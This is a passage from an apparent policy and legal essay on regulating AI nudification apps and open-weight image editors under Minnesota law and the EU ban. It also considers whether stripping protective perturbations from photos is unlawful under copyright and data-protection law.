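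App stores and payment firms are less clear targets. The Minnesota act doesn't mention them, and an app store is not a tool for nudifying pictures. But once a service is plainly illegal, app stores have good reason to remove it and card companies have good reason to stop processing its payments. These steps could matter more than fines against a small operator abroad who would never pay one.

Making these services harder to find and pay for should prevent some harm, because many users seem to be casual and people who act on impulse are probably the easiest to discourage. According to material submitted to Minnesota legislators, 16 nudification sites received 200 million visits in the first half of 2024.

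Early evidence suggests poor compliance in Europe. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU a day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge enforcement, but the operators had known the date since July, and most evidently didn't feel they had to leave the EU market.

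Open-weight models are much harder to regulate, because no company can refuse Bob's requests when he runs an image editor on his own computer. The AI Act's duties for users don't apply to purely personal, non-professional use. The law can still restrict what developers do before release, and the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices. It is less clear whether publishing only the weights, without an app, counts as supplying an AI system.

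Minnesota's act raises a similar question. A developer who has published a model's weights no longer controls the copies, and may argue that the act's exemption applies because running them takes technical skill. The state could answer that the exemption concerns skill in shaping the picture, not in installing software.

Even a careful developer has limited control over a model with downloadable weights, because other people can retrain it to weaken safeguards like those in FLUX.1 Kontext. The developer also can't recall copies already on thousands of computers.

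Perturbations can still help in cases that the tool laws don't reach. Because they are part of the photo, they can interfere with an editor on Bob's own computer or a site whose owner ignores regulators, if they survive processing and transfer to the model Bob uses. They also apply to any kind of edit, while the nudification laws cover only intimate or sexual pictures. A fake picture of Alice taking a bribe, for example, breaks neither Minnesota's law nor the new European ban.

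### Whether the law protects the perturbation itself

Someone might strip the protective perturbation from a photo before editing it. No statute or court decision seems to settle whether removing it is unlawful in itself, so the answer depends on how older laws might apply.

The closest candidate in the US is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the Minnesota lawyers cite only as a comparison. It prohibits breaking a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, but a perturbation doesn't control access, because anyone can view the photo. Another part of the act covers measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, which include the right to make altered versions of a work. A perturbation that prevents editing might qualify, but that part bans only making or supplying tools for getting past the measure, so it might apply to someone who sells a removal tool but wouldn't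 apply to Bob.

EU copyright law covers more. It requires member states to act against people who knowingly get around an "effective" technical measure. Such measures include encryption, copy controls and processes that transform the work, so a perturbation could qualify. But a measure is effective only if it achieves its protective purpose, and Bob could argue that a perturbation doesn't if ordinary compression removes it.

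Copyright also normally belongs first to whoever took the photo, so Alice could rely on it for a selfie but not for a portrait by a friend or a school photographer, unless they transferred the rights to her.

Under EU data-protection law, a recognisable photo of a person is personal data, so a company that cleans or edits it needs a lawful basis, whether or not the photo carries a perturbation. An individual who does the same for purely personal purposes is exempt, but probably not after publishing the result to the world. The law also lets people use automated means to object to some kinds of processing, but an invisible pattern that no service recognises as an objection is unlikely to count as one.

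Removing the protection could still matter as evidence. If prosecutors in England and Wales could show that Bob knew the photo was protected and deliberately cleaned it, he would struggle to claim that he reasonably believed Alice consented. Removal alone would not prove that he knew, because an app may clean every photo automatically and a well-made perturbation is hard to see.
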